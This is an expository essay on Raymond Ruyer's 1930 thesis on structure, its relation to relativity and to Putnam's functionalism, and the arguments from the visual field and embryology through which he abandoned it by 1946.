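# Raymond Ruyer's early structuralism: the thesis of 1930, its abandonment, and his later denial of machine minds

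## The thesis of 1930 and its claim that everything is form in space and time

Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) was a French philosopher of science and metaphysician who spent most of his career at the University of Nancy. He wrote about twenty books and is known mainly for the later ones, in which he attacks the idea that living things are machines and defends a form of panpsychism, the view that something like mind is present in all real individual beings. But in his doctoral thesis of 1930, he held that everything real, including minds, is structure in space and time. He gave up this view over the next fifteen years and later denied that the structure of a machine could amount to a mind.

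Ruyer came from Plainfaing, in the Vosges. In 1921 he entered the École normale supérieure, the elite Paris college, in first place (Carbou, *La critique sociale de Raymond Ruyer*). In 1924 he took the top mark in the philosophy agrégation, the national examination for teachers (Smith 2017, *Raymond Ruyer and the Metaphysics of Absolute Forms*). His first post was at a high school in Saint-Brieuc. The French doctorate then required a main thesis and a shorter one, and Ruyer published both with Alcan in Paris in 1930. The main thesis, *Esquisse d'une philosophie de la structure* ("Sketch of a philosophy of structure"), is 370 pages long. Its full text does not appear to be online, so the quotations from it here come from scholars who give page numbers.

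The shorter thesis, *L'humanité de l'avenir d'après Cournot*, concerns the future of humankind as foreseen by Antoine Augustin Cournot, the nineteenth-century mathematician and philosopher. Cournot divided reality into the material, the living and the rational, and he expected the rational to gain ground on the living. Planning and statistical regularity would take over social life, and wars and heroism would dwindle. Gagnon (2017), in *Ruyer and Simondon on Technological Inventiveness and Form Outlasting Its Medium*, reads the book as an attempt to apply to society the *Esquisse*'s idea of a mechanical order among many interacting elements. Still, the shorter thesis is an odd companion to the *Esquisse*, where Ruyer seems to dismiss human-centred questions about where societies are heading, as Gagnon notes in *La métaphysique de Raymond Ruyer dans son rapport à la théologie naturelle* (2016).

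Ruyer wanted to reform mechanism, the view that parts arranged in space and acting on one another explain things fully. Its seventeenth-century defenders compared nature to watches, levers and pulleys. In a watch each wheel pushes the next, and no wheel responds to the watch as a whole. Ruyer called this kind of action "de proche en proche", from neighbour to neighbour. Fruteau de Laclos (2017), in *Comment Ruyer est devenu Ruyer*, pairs the phrase with the Latin tag *partes extra partes*, parts outside parts.

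Ruyer's structures are physical things with a size, a place and a date. His structuralism therefore differs from that of the French structuralists of the 1960s, such as Claude Lévi-Strauss, who studied myths, languages and kinship rules as systems in which each term's value depends on how it differs from the others. Gagnon also calls Ruyer's position "formism", the view that forms, in a strictly geometrical and mechanical sense, suffice to describe all of reality, including mental states and religious ideas.

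### What Ruyer took from relativity

According to *«Come i cirri delle piante rampicanti»* (Cavedagna and Poccia, 2016), Ruyer called the theory of relativity his "starting point" but did not treat its results as final. In Newton's physics, bodies occupy a three-dimensional space while time passes, and a dropped stone falls because the Earth pulls it. Relativity joins time to space as a fourth dimension. The elements of this four-dimensional world are point-events, each a "here" with a date, and a stone's whole history is a line of such events, called its world-line. Einstein also identified inertial mass, a body's resistance to being pushed, with gravitational mass, its response to gravity. Because the two are the same, all bodies fall alike, and the stone's fall can be explained without a pull, as its path through curved space-time.

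General relativity appealed to Ruyer because it explained gravitation by the shape of space-time instead of by a force. He returned to the point in a 1932 article, writing that in a small enough region of a gravitational field one can always choose a frame of reference in which gravitation disappears, but that no choice of frame removes the "fold" in space-time. A person in a freely falling lift, for example, feels no gravity. But two stones dropped side by side from a great height drift towards each other, because both fall towards the Earth's centre, and changing the frame does not remove this drift. In mathematical terms, a suitable choice of coordinates gives the gravitational potentials their flat values at any one point and makes their first derivatives vanish there, but a curvature tensor that is nonzero in one set of coordinates is nonzero in all of them. Ruyer used this to define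 the real as a structure that no choice of observing instruments can erase.

His commentators disagree about what happens to time in this picture. Cavedagna and Poccia think he reduces it to space, so that time is one kind of order among the parts of space and every structure has a time of its own. Fruteau de Laclos is more cautious. Henri Bergson, the best-known French philosopher of the day, had inspired the complaint that physicists "spatialise" time, and Fruteau de Laclos replies that relativity makes space temporal just as much as it makes time spatial. Ruyer's own definition of form mentions both, which slightly favours the second reading. On either of them a thing's history belongs to its shape, and this is the part the rest of the doctrine needs. (He later decided that relativity, too, was a theory of step-by-step action and had given him less than he thought.)

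### The quarrel with Brunschvicg and Meyerson

Léon Brunschvicg, the most influential of the other Paris philosophers who had read Einstein, drew a conclusion that Ruyer considered backwards. He had taught Ruyer at the École normale, and Carbou describes his idealism and Bergson's philosophy as the official French thought of the 1920s. Brunschvicg held that minds invent all form. He thought relativity shows the inventive power of the intellect, and that there is no thing in itself behind the phenomena the intellect organises. Émile Meyerson, an epistemologist whom Ruyer continued to cite all his life, agreed that reason brings the forms but considered himself a realist. He thought that reason tries to reduce everything to identity and that nature resists, and he called this resistance "the irrational".

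Ruyer thought Brunschvicg and Meyerson both made the mistake of starting inside the mind and then asking how to get from there to the world. Brunschvicg concludes that the mind only ever deals with itself, while Meyerson doubts whether it will reach things at all. Fruteau de Laclos sums up Ruyer's answer as the claim that form is the real itself. On this view the problem does not arise, because things already have their forms, and a mind is one more structure, which receives and copies those forms. Ruyer also objected to Brunschvicg's favorite quip, that the history of Egypt is the history of Egyptology. He thought it inept, since the world does not vanish when somebody stops looking at it.

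This appeal to common sense will not move an idealist, who can point out that physicists' minds also produced curvature tensors. The argument from the fold is a better reply, because observers choose their frame of reference but not the curvature. Ruyer may have been unfair to Meyerson. Fruteau de Laclos observes that in several passages of the *Esquisse* (pp. 30–32, 223–232, 284–285) Ruyer seems to write as if Meyerson thought relativity had dissolved the matter of the world into rational form. That view would put Meyerson close to Brunschvicg, though Ruyer knew well what separated them.

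### From point-events to composite forms

Ruyer's central claim, on the second page, is that the diversity of the real world "comes only from the diversity of forms". He uses "form" and "structure" interchangeably, and defines form as a "set of positions in space and time" (p. 17).

Ruyer argues (pp. 32–33) that the element of forms, which occupies these positions, has no form itself, so one can say only that it is the set of "heres", the point-events of the relativists. A classical atomist would say instead that small solid bodies occupy the positions. Ruyer calls his definition the only possible one of the true atom, the one atom in which nobody risks discovering components some day. The remark was topical in 1930, since physicists had fairly recently found a nucleus and electrons inside the atom of the chemists. A point-event has no components to discover because there is nothing to it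 beyond its place and date. For the same reason it explains nothing on its own, and all explanation must come from arrangement.

This leads to the principle on which Ruyer's whole construction rests: "Every form is original" (p. 36). The elements of a composite form stay what they are, but the whole has new properties that follow directly from its nature. He later puts this in symbols, where A placed beside B gives (AB), a new form (p. 125).

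Suppose the steel head of a hammer (A) and its wooden handle (B) lie a foot apart on a bench. By Ruyer's definition, the two in that position are already a form, though an uninteresting one. When the handle is fitted into the head, the steel stays as hard and heavy as before, and the wood as long and light. But a hand at one end can now swing the weight at the other through a wide arc, fast enough to drive a nail, which neither part could do alone. This new power comes from the arrangement of the two parts, not from a third ingredient added by the carpenter.

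The example also shows how much the notation abbreviates. If the handle were fastened flat across the striking face, A would still be beside B, but the result would be useless as a hammer. "Beside" therefore has to stand for one exact set of positions, including whatever contact and friction keep the head from flying off. Ruyer's general word for what holds the elements of a thing together is *liaison*, or link, and in 1930 he treats links as part of the form. The fitted hammer and the two pieces on the bench therefore differ only in how their parts are arranged. Both are forms in the full sense, and at this stage Ruyer has no separate class of mere heaps.

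### Against materialism, and still a mechanist

Ruyer believed that everything is physical and that minds are arrangements of parts, but he refused to be called a materialist because materialists take isolated points of matter as the basic reality (p. 104). He objects that scientists posit groups, intervals, fields and waves, all of which involve links from the start. Our own presence in the world is also evidence against isolated points, he argues, since sensation gives us an extended and complex whole. He says he agrees on this with the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who had attacked "simple location", the assumption that a bit of matter is just where it is and can be fully described without mentioning any other place or time.

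In a 1933 article on what was living and what was dead in materialism, Ruyer kept its view that every reality is at bottom a physical fact or event, with a location, a shape and a date. He called this view "physicism" and apologised for the barbarous word. Gagnon accordingly classes the thesis as physicalism, but denies that it was materialism in the sense then current. Vaillant (2021), in *Raymond Ruyer, l'impatience métaphysique*, calls the thesis a renovated mechanism that accounts for matter, life and mind on a single plane.

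Cavedagna and Poccia go further and describe a physicalism that is equally a holism, because each level of structure has its own properties and laws. In Ruyer's account, the whole has new properties but does not change its parts, which "remain what they are", and the blow still travels through the hammer step by step, from hand to handle to head to nail. A mechanist can accept holism about properties as long as causes still act between neighbouring parts. Ruyer accepted it on those terms, so Carbou's phrase "strict mechanism" is also defensible, provided it refers to how things act and leaves open what they are made of.

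The same outlook left metaphysics little to do. Near the start of the book, Ruyer says that philosophy cannot claim to hold the key to a mystery (pp. 11–12). The world, he says, "is not a Sphinx" setting riddles. It exists, we are part of it, and a philosopher does best to present the real forms with as little talk as possible. He adds, in a dig at Bergson, that an appeal to intuition would only be more talk. As Gagnon reconstructs the argument, metaphysicians try to answer questions that interest only human beings, and once someone has described the framework of real things there is nothing further to look for. An acceptable metaphysics would trace structures as far as they go and identify what stays constant in them, rather than measure this world against a realm of perfect models. Ruyer called his own position "positivism and absolute realism" (pp. 214, 216), and the two halves are in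 tension. No measurement could establish that form is *all* there is, so that claim is itself metaphysical, and Ruyer needed it to declare metaphysics finished.

### Structure, functioning and the arrival of new forms

Cavedagna and Poccia point out a difficulty in Ruyer's concept of structure, which is that structure and functioning are defined in terms of each other. A structure in his sense necessarily functions, and by functioning it continues to structure itself. A watch's structure, for example, is whatever makes it run as it does, and its running is whatever a thing with that structure does. They see that this circularity could look fatal, and they try to turn it to advantage. They argue that every structure counts both as a whole in itself and as a part of some larger structure, so that each level becomes the material of the next, and they express this in the formula 1 = 1 + n. This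 is a suggestive picture of how structures build on one another, but it does not really remove the circularity.

Ruyer's definition on page 17 offers a simpler solution. The positions that make up a form are positions in time as well as space. A cogwheel's turning over one hour is just the set of places its teeth occupy at each moment, so its functioning is its structure followed through time and doesn't need a separate definition. A watch that nobody winds is a problem for this view, because it can run but nothing in its actual history corresponds to the running. According to Cavedagna and Poccia, Ruyer's forms already contain their possible ways of functioning, much as an engineer speaks of degrees of freedom. A door hinge has one degree of freedom, which the shape of its pin and plates determines whether or not anyone moves the door. This is a reasonable answer for hinges, but it relies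 on how metal behaves when pushed, and so on laws, which Ruyer assigns to each structure as its own. The theory therefore needs a law about what *would* happen to be just one more present fact about a shape, which is open to question.

The early Ruyer was a strict actualist, meaning he held that only what is present here and now is real, with no hidden potential behind it. Odi Philosophy's *Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) French Philosopher* describes a version of actualism that Ruyer later set out to refute, in which any real being is a set of discrete parts in a fixed structure that one could specify in advance. In 1930 he held that forms are wholly given as they are and lack nothing. But he also held that every form is original, and wrote of "the novelty of each instant of the world" (p. 46). This raises the question of where an oak comes from if it does not exist in the acorn even as a potential.

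Ruyer's answer was interference. When structures meet, they modify one another, so that some forms appear and others disappear. A hammer, a nail and two planks come together to make a joint. When a handle snaps, two shorter pieces of wood, each a complete form, replace it. Creation and destruction are then the same kind of event, and neither requires anything held in reserve. In an essay on death from 1932–33, Ruyer compared the beings with the most complicated links to pioneers on a new continent. They arrive on a still empty storey of reality, then collide, attack and change one another. Cavedagna and Poccia add that the scheme requires Ruyer to drop Leibniz's principle that two things alike in every respect are one thing. Two hammers from the same mould must count as two, or putting the second beside the first would add nothing. Ruyer can easily give up the principle because he defines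 forms by position.

Interference explains when a new form appears and from which ingredients, but not why the results should ever be more organised than what went into them. Collisions destroy things at least as readily as they build them, and the second law of thermodynamics says that total disorder in a closed system does not decrease. Ruyer saw the conflict and, according to Cavedagna and Poccia, set the law aside as a scientific finding that philosophers should not make absolute. This is awkward, because he had taken his own starting point from another scientific finding.

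Interference also doesn't explain why a combination has the particular new property it has. On page 125 Ruyer says only that "we confine ourselves" to stating that A beside B gives (AB). In 1954 he formulated what he called Meyerson's dilemma: either we understand a phenomenon by deducing it from others, and its novelty disappears, or we accept the novelty as absolute and give up understanding it. The *Esquisse* takes the second option. Ruyer comes close to admitting this towards the end of the book, when he writes that if form is enough to carry the whole mystery of the world, then each form is in a sense as mysterious as the entire world (p. 365).

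## Mind as structure, and how far this anticipates functionalism

In the *Esquisse*, Ruyer first discusses the forms of things outside us, then forms whose links lie in a brain. He holds that both have the same kind of being. As Cavedagna and Poccia put it, a field of consciousness (everything someone is aware of at a given moment) is a structure with special links, the cerebral ones. On Ruyer's view, a conscious sensation, like the form of a hammer, can exist without anyone perceiving it.

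"Special" might mean different in kind or only more complicated. If the cerebral links differed in kind, Ruyer would be restoring the old division between mind and matter under another name. His essay on death favours the second reading, because there he ranks beings by how complicated their links are. But then he has to say why a complicated arrangement should feel like anything when a simple one does not, and the principle that every form is original lets him assert this but doesn't explain it. Gagnon places the early Ruyer close to Samuel Alexander, who argued in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920) that the whole world is made of space-time and that mind emerges as a new quality once a configuration is complex enough. Gagnon adds that Ruyer did not accept this emergentism, but the books he cites as evidence date from 1952 and 1970. It is hard to see how Ruyer's principle of 1930 differs from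 Alexander's emergentism.

### The tree and the circle

Ruyer gave his clearest illustration in 1963, in an account of his career for a volume of self-presentations by French philosophers. In the passage Carbou quotes, he writes that a tree "is only a system of curvatures and torsions of space-time". He adds that a person's conscious representation of the tree, which comes from modulations of the cortex, is also only a structural system. Scientific knowledge is therefore, for him, a correspondence between structures that can always be improved.

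When someone looks at an oak, light from the branches forms a pattern on the retina, and the nerves pass it on, much altered, to the cortex. For the pattern in the cortex to correspond to the oak, the relations among its parts need only match those among the oak's parts, as the wiggles in a record's silent groove match a melody. Nothing in the cortex is tall or green, or has to be tree-shaped. The correspondence can also be partly wrong. A straight stick half under water looks bent, and running a hand along it corrects the mistake.

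Ruyer wrote the tree passage thirty-three years after the thesis and long after he had rejected it, so the passage's wording is weak evidence of his views in 1930. But the doctrine can be securely attributed to the thesis, since Fruteau de Laclos finds in it a mind that copies the forms of things. He adds that this doctrine forced Ruyer into psychology, because Ruyer now had to explain how a brain makes its copy. In summarizing Ruyer, Carbou also includes the views that consciousness is primary and that a brain is how one consciousness appears to another. Those views belong to a later stage, since in 1930 Ruyer did not treat consciousness as primary.

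The example of the circle comes from the thesis. According to Conrad (2017), in *La finalité-harmonie*, Ruyer at that time took both the chalk circle and the idea of a circle to be merely spatial structures, forms of a "natural geometry". The pairing is surprising because a chalk line has thickness and wobbles, while the geometer's circle is perfectly round and its line has no thickness. For this reason, philosophers since Plato have been tempted to place the geometer's circle outside space and time, as an essence that all round objects imperfectly copy. Ruyer replies that an essence "is only an existence, but in a brain" (p. 320).

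This gets rid of Plato's second world, but the structure in the brain is now as particular as the chalk, with a place, a date and a limited amount of detail. When a teacher and a pupil both think of the circle, there are two structures in two brains, and Ruyer needs to explain what makes them ideas of the same figure. He can say that they correspond to each other, but he cannot so easily say why they are ideas of a perfect circle, because nothing perfectly round exists for them to correspond to. A more promising answer would be that an idea of a circle is whatever lets someone draw a circle with compasses, tell it from an ellipse and work out its area. But that defines the idea by what it does, and Ruyer's stated definition of form refers only to positions.

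There is also the old worry about a regress of observers. If seeing a tree means having a replica of it in the head, somebody in the head seems to be needed to see the replica, and then another observer inside that one. Conrad finds the beginnings of Ruyer's answer already in the thesis. Our eyes must be some distance from a tree to see it, and we wrongly imagine a self at a similar distance from its own perception. Ruyer called this a "mise en scène", a staging. Without the imaginary spectator, the regress never starts. Ruyer later built much of his philosophy on this point, using the visual field as his example.

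A different objection comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who raised it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman argued that, given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that reproduce any pattern. If knowledge were only sameness of pattern, then a heap of sand with enough grains could know an oak. Ruyer has part of an answer, because his relations are physical positions and links, not whatever a logician can define, and because the tree has to act on the brain that copies it. In the essay on death he compares the field of consciousness to a windmill or a weathervane, which the world drives but which turns in its own way. He adds that "we have ideas only as trees have leaves". He says consciousness began as an instrument of adaptation, like the tendrils of a climbing plant, and its nature did not change when people found that they could use it to reconstruct the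 layout of the universe.

### The conscious automaton

Gagnon reports that Ruyer concluded that if a mind is an arrangement, with no separate soul, then anyone who could make the arrangement could make a mind. On this view, the only reason we cannot build a conscious automaton is that some of the links still escape us, and if we could reconstitute them all, we would have reconstituted the whole phenomenon. Gagnon paraphrases Ruyer and gives no page number, so it's unwise to rely on the exact wording. But the claim agrees with everything else in the thesis, and with Vaillant, who says that in his mechanist beginnings Ruyer sought to show that mind could be reduced to mechanical functioning.

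How bold this claim is depends on what Ruyer meant by an automaton. If he meant an atom-for-atom copy of a conscious person, anyone who thinks that a mind depends entirely on the physical state of a body must agree that the copy would be conscious. Even someone who believes that only living tissue can think could agree, because the copy would be living tissue. The claim becomes controversial if he meant a machine built of metal and wire, and if such a machine can have all the links that matter. Gagnon's paraphrase fits either reading. Later in the same text, he speaks of rebuilding the links of "a living brain", which suggests the first reading, but there he is discussing Ruyer's position in 1937.

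### What functionalists mean by a mental state

The bolder claim sounds like functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever its material. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed this view in a series of papers in the 1960s, using the abstract description of a computing machine as his model. For example, suppose a machine sells a ticket for two coins. In state A, a coin produces nothing and moves the machine to state B. In state B, a coin releases a ticket and moves the machine back to A. State B is just the state in which one more coin will release a ticket. A machine built with cogs and one built with a chip can therefore both have a state B, although they share no parts.

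Putnam proposed that pain is a state of this sort in a much larger table, with probabilities in place of certainties. Ned Block's *Le fonctionnalisme face au problème des qualia*, a French version of a 1978 essay, gives a definition loose enough for most functionalists to accept. It defines a type of mental state as a disposition to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states, given certain sensory inputs and existing mental states. The reference to other mental states distinguishes this from behaviourism, which defines each mental state by outward behaviour alone. For example, whether someone in pain takes a painkiller depends on whether they believe it works and want the pain to stop.

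Putnam argued against the identity theory of the 1950s, whose defenders held that a sensation such as pain is one particular kind of brain process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in two premises. The first is that distinct physical kinds can realise any given mental kind. The second is that if distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them. Therefore, no mental kind is identical to a physical kind. The argument is valid, so an opponent has to attack a premise, usually the first. Putnam thought the first very likely on empirical grounds. An octopus can presumably feel pain, and its nervous system is so unlike a mammal's that it would be surprising to find the same physical and chemical state in both.

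No commentator seems to have called Ruyer's thesis a forerunner of functionalism. *Du parallélisme au fonctionnalisme contemporain* instead compares Putnam with Spinoza, because both reject a separate mental substance without identifying mental states with brain states. Discussions that mention Ruyer alongside Putnam draw on the later Ruyer and treat him as an opponent. *Part VI: Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, an essay on the blog Footnotes2Plato, uses him against Putnam and Jerry Fodor. Any argument that the early Ruyer anticipated functionalism therefore has to be based on the doctrines themselves.

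### A mind in another material

Ruyer and the functionalists both do without a mental substance, and both think that a conscious artefact is possible in principle. But Ruyer's denial of the soul is stronger. Putnam did not believe in souls, but he said more than once that functionalism is logically compatible with dualism, since a soul, if there were such a thing, could pass through the states of a machine table as well as a brain could. Ruyer's definition of mind excludes souls because they have no position in space.

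For a functionalist, a ticket machine with cogs and one with a chip are in the same state when each is one coin short of a ticket. But by Ruyer's definition they are two different sets of positions, hence two forms, and every form is original. A machine that went through the steps of a human brain a thousand times more slowly could follow the same table, but its parts would occupy different positions in time, so its form would differ too. Functional roles also include what would happen if somebody inserted a coin that is in fact never inserted, which raises the same difficulty as the unwound watch.

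Ruyer's thesis neither rules out nor guarantees a mind in another material, though he would have to object to that wording, because for him material is itself arrangement. A steel hammer-head and a brass one with the same outline differ in form when examined closely enough, since steel and brass are different structures of smaller parts. He therefore cannot say, as Putnam can, that the same form might occur in different materials. He can say that a silicon brain would be a new form with new properties, and that consciousness might be among them. To guarantee that it would be conscious, he would need a rule that identifies which links matter for consciousness and lets the rest vary, and such a rule would bring him most of the way to functionalism.

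Ruyer's theory of knowledge is one place to look for such a rule, but it counts against the functionalist reading. It does allow two very different things, an oak and a patch of cortex, to share a structure, so perhaps nerve cells and silicon could share one too. Functionalists use a similar idea when they speak of functional isomorphism, a matching between the states of two systems that preserves how each state leads to the next. But in Ruyer's theory, the patch of cortex that matches an oak is knowledge of an oak, not another oak. By the same reasoning, a computer whose states matched those of a brain might be very good knowledge of that brain and still not be a mind. Ruyer does not appear to have argued this in 1930, but his premises lead to it more easily than to Putnam's functionalism.

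In his essay, Block imagines the population of China linked by radio, with each person doing the work of one nerve cell and the whole country controlling an artificial body by the same table as a human brain. A functionalist seems obliged to grant that this system could be in pain, which Block finds hard to believe. The early Ruyer could deny that it has a mind without giving up anything in his thesis, because a billion people with radios, spread over a continent, do not form the arrangement found in a skull. But the same view would require him to explain an octopus's pain as a different form that happens to have a similar property.

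Berger (2017) calls Ruyer's view "pan-mechanism", which covers only how things act. Gagnon's word, "physicalism", is safer than "functionalism". He uses it to mean that nothing escapes the tried methods by which science reached a universal point of view, and he takes the thesis to imply that nothing is unobservable in principle. But the word is very broad, and most functionalists have also been physicalists. Among physicalists, the Ruyer of 1930 is closer to the identity theorists whom Putnam attacked than to the functionalists, since he held that a mind is a particular arrangement in a particular brain. He differed from the identity theorists in caring only about the arrangement, which is why his conscious automaton seems more modern than the theory behind it.

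## Why Ruyer gave up the view between 1932 and 1946

Ruyer gave up the thesis in two steps. Between 1932 and 1937 he concluded that consciousness cannot be an arrangement of parts that act only on their neighbours. Between 1938 and 1946 he concluded that an embryo's growth depends on something that is not present in the egg as an arrangement.

The earliest articles stay close to the *Esquisse*. In 1932, as Cavedagna and Poccia report, Ruyer still wrote that outside the nature of things "there is nothing". He also rejected a theory then popular among realists, that each real thing has an objective and a subjective side. In a 1934 article he argued that sensations are in our heads. Some realists held that when a person sees a star, their consciousness is where the star is. But the star's light has to travel to the eye, and the star may have burned out long before it arrives. In Gagnon's summary,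 Ruyer replied that knowledge is possible only in one highly organised portion of space, the one inside the skull.

So far this is the old doctrine, but in the same article Ruyer also called subjectivity "only another name" for being. He said that classical materialism is as absurd as the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the definition of God. He thought materialists start from an abstract description of matter and expect to derive something real from it. The complaint also applies to his own thesis, because a "set of positions in space and time" is an abstract description too.

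### The visual field

Ruyer's main argument against his earlier view concerns what it is like to see several things at once. He set it out in *La Conscience et le Corps* ("Consciousness and the body", 1937) and repeated it for the rest of his life. *La lecture et ses implications* (Ruyer 1966), a short paper on reading, gives a late and very clear version. Suppose somebody spreads a pack of cards face up on a table. Each card has its own place in the view, but the person sees them all together and can pick out any of them without searching, even if they are in no order.

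Light from the cards forms a pattern on the retina, and nerves carry it step by step to the visual area at the back of the brain, with each cell acting on the next. Ruyer denies that something in the brain then looks over the pattern and takes it in as a whole. If a "phantom eye" had to scan the pattern, he argues, this eye would have a field of its own, which another eye would have to scan, and so on without end. An inner observer could unify the cards only by already having a unified view of them, which is what needed explaining. Ruyer concludes that the field is present to itself as a whole, without an observer.

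He called this *survol absolu*, usually translated as absolute survey. *Survol* means flying over. A pilot can see a whole town at once because the plane is above it, in a dimension that the streets do not occupy. The visual field is "absolute" because nothing has to be above it. In *There Is No Subconscious*, an essay published after his death, Ruyer supports this by pointing out that people do not see the edges of their visual field. A patient whose detached retina has been repaired does not see a new border, and notices only that some things at the side have disappeared.

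Ruyer had already dismissed the inner spectator in 1930, so his old theory left only an arrangement of parts in the cortex. He now thought that such an arrangement could not be a view of anything, since each part would respond only to its neighbours and the cards would never be together anywhere. Gagnon says the unity of the visual field forced Ruyer to admit that mechanical models had failed.

The regress is a good argument against inner observers, but it does not rule out every mechanism. A mechanist can say that seeing the cards together consists in being able to compare them, point to them and move any of them, and that a brain can do all this if its distant parts exchange signals. Gagnon mentions the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who regards the felt unity of consciousness as a by-product of separate modules. Ruyer could answer that the mechanist's account explains what the person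 can do with the cards but not how the cards look. His case therefore depends on trusting how the field appears to the person who has it. Gagnon also sees a tension in Ruyer's view, because a field without edges seems to have no location, yet Ruyer insists that it is in the head.

### From every structure to true forms

In 1930 Ruyer held that every consciousness is a structure. By 1937, as Fruteau de Laclos puts it, he had discovered that every structure is a consciousness. The second claim does not follow from the first, so Ruyer needed further premises.

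One premise was that the brain a surgeon observes and the visual field its owner experiences are the same thing. In Ruyer's words, the soul is the form "in itself" of what others observe as a body. Vaillant describes this as turning materialism round. The materialist's account of the brain is correct as far as it goes, but it describes only how a brain appears from outside. The other premise was that brain tissue does not differ in kind from other living tissue, or from a single-celled animal. If there is something behind the outward appearance of the brain, the one case we know from within, Ruyer thought there is probably something behind the appearance of other living things too. In a 1935 article he called this reasoning, which treats the human mind as a sample of reality, "the great natural way of philosophy".

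A single sample is a weak basis for a claim about everything, especially when the sample is a human brain. Ruyer thought the alternative was worse, because anyone who denies consciousness to the rest of nature has to explain how it suddenly appears in us. He refused to treat the human self as a "metaphysical foundling". He also meant less by "consciousness" than the word suggests. He distinguished secondary consciousness, which animals with brains have when their senses bring them images of other things, from primary consciousness, which is only a form's presence to itself. An amoeba has primary consciousness without having any images or thoughts.

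Even so, the doctrine covered too much. Vaillant notes that it gave a subjectivity to sticks and bricks as well as to elephants and sycamores, and nobody could say what the subjectivity of a brick was. Ruyer therefore distinguished true forms, which hold themselves together as units, from aggregates, which are collections without inner unity. Molecules, cells and brains are true forms, while clouds and heaps of sand are aggregates. According to Gagnon, "structure" and "form" stopped being interchangeable in the 1937 book. "Structure" came to mean what scientists record in their snapshots of a thing, and "form" came to mean its real organisation.

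A true form differs from an aggregate in how its elements are linked. Smith lists examples from Ruyer that all look round: a nebula, a rainbow, a metal ball, a soap bubble and an amoeba at rest. Different things hold them together, but the difference is not visible in their shape. Seen from the air, a crowd moving through a city flows like a liquid, and the laws of fluids describe its motion well, but they give no information about the people in it. In a water molecule, by contrast, the atoms share electrons, and Ruyer says the hydrogen is not simply beside the oxygen. The formula of 1930, in which A beside B gives a new form (AB), no longer holds in general. In 1930 the hammer was a form in the full sense, but on the new view it is an aggregate of true forms, and its unity comes from the carpenter.

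Ruyer's criterion may put the hammer in the wrong class. Some of the electrons in a piece of steel also spread through the whole piece, so if shared electrons are enough for a true form, the hammer-head qualifies. To exclude it, Ruyer would have to say that a true form also actively maintains itself, which is easier to show for an amoeba than for a water molecule.

### The egg and its missing plan

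None of this yet required Ruyer to give up actualism, since a visual field is present here and now. He turned to living things in a lecture to the Société française de philosophie on 26 November 1938, "Le 'psychologique' et le 'vital'". Fruteau de Laclos explains that Ruyer worked there with two fields, the psychological and the physical, and had already moved the physics of the very small into the psychological field. Life was the place where the psychological enters the physical, and hardly a field of its own. It was "a sort of colonisation" in which something like a mind imperfectly dominates physical processes.

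In the same year Ruyer published an article on the amoeba, which moves, catches prey and digests it without muscles, nerves or a stomach. He drew on H. S. Jennings, a biologist who had studied single-celled animals at the start of the century. Jennings reported that *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled animal, can respond to the same irritant in different ways. It may bend aside, reverse the beat of its hairs, contract or finally let go and swim off. Vaillant notes that researchers at Harvard Medical School replicated these observations in 2019. The observations are good evidence that a single cell can behave flexibly, but not that it is present to itself.

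In 1939 Ruyer published a long article on causality in biology. He distinguished ascending causality, in which parts affect the whole, from descending causality, in which a form governs the parts. The stones of a house do not explain its shape, because nobody would have put them in those places without a form to follow. Once in place, the stones press on one another and may crack a wall or make it lean, which is ascending causality. A melody also shows descending causality, since a theme governs the order of the notes and the notes do not cause one another. Ruyer's declared opponent was the Belgian philosopher Eugène Dupréel, who thought that new forms arise when parts gradually consolidate. Fruteau de Laclos observes that Ruyer was also arguing against himself.

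The house and the melody don't refute actualism, however, because the Ruyer of 1930 would have said that the form they follow is a structure in the brain of the architect or composer. The embryo is the important case because an egg has no architect.

An actualist can explain how an embryo develops in two ways. Either the egg already contains the adult's form, which is preformation, or the form is a new result of interactions between neighbouring parts. If preformation means that the egg contains a tiny adult, this adult must contain eggs with still tinier adults in them, and so on for every later generation. Fruteau de Laclos remarks that one has to be a Leibniz to accept this without flinching. Embryologists had also shown that the parts of an animal form progressively, as cells multiply and differentiate. Ruyer rejected a subtler version as well, in which the egg contains a record of the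 adult instead of a miniature. In his 1963 self-presentation he wrote that the egg "cannot contain this complexity in advance", whether as a trace or as an architect's plan.

Experiments on embryos seemed to exclude both options. Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and got two complete, smaller larvae. Ruyer describes similar experiments on newts by Hans Spemann. When a thread tied tightly round the egg divides the region where the animal's symmetry begins, two embryos develop, but a loose thread produces a single Y-shaped animal with two heads. If a plan had been spread through the egg, each half should have had half of it and built half an animal. A disturbance this large should also have wrecked the embryo if the animal simply resulted from parts pushing on their neighbours. Ruyer inferred that the guiding form was not among the parts that Spemann had divided.

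In another experiment, embryologists grafted tissue between newts and frogs. Newt larvae have thin rods called balancers on their heads, and tadpoles have suckers. Undifferentiated frog tissue grafted onto a newt's head grows suckers. The place on the host determines that the graft will form an organ for clinging, but the graft's species determines which one. Ruyer compares the graft to a child asked to recite a poem. The request starts the recitation but does not supply the words. A simple chemical can start the growth of an organ for the same reason that a trace of vanilla can bring back memories of a whole childhood.

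He therefore concluded that a species' form is a kind of memory, which he called potential, and that this memory is real without being a present arrangement of parts. He was still hesitant in 1939, when, as Fruteau de Laclos quotes him, he said only that everything happens "as if" there were a second world of forms behind this one, and wondered why forms with plenty of room elsewhere would try to squeeze into ours. In *Éléments de psycho-biologie* (1946) he asserted it. Carbou quotes the book's definition of potential as a formal theme that governs "the succession of structures" we see in time, and adds that every true form requires one. Hunger is an ordinary example of such a theme. Ruyer's contemporary Albert Burloud described it as one tendency that can be carried out through many different movements.

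This ended Ruyer's actualism, because the potential that guides an embryo is not located in space. It also reversed his account of links. In 1930 he treated a link as part of the arrangement, but in the 1946 book he describes the arrangement as only "the spatial symptom" of more fundamental connecting forces, in a passage quoted in Sauvagnargues's *The Organizing Dynamism and Its Egg* (2025). Sauvagnargues notes that Ruyer wanted to turn round the title of a book by the embryologist Albert Dalcq, *L'Œuf et son dynamisme organisateur* ("The egg and its organising dynamism"), and speak of the dynamism and its egg.

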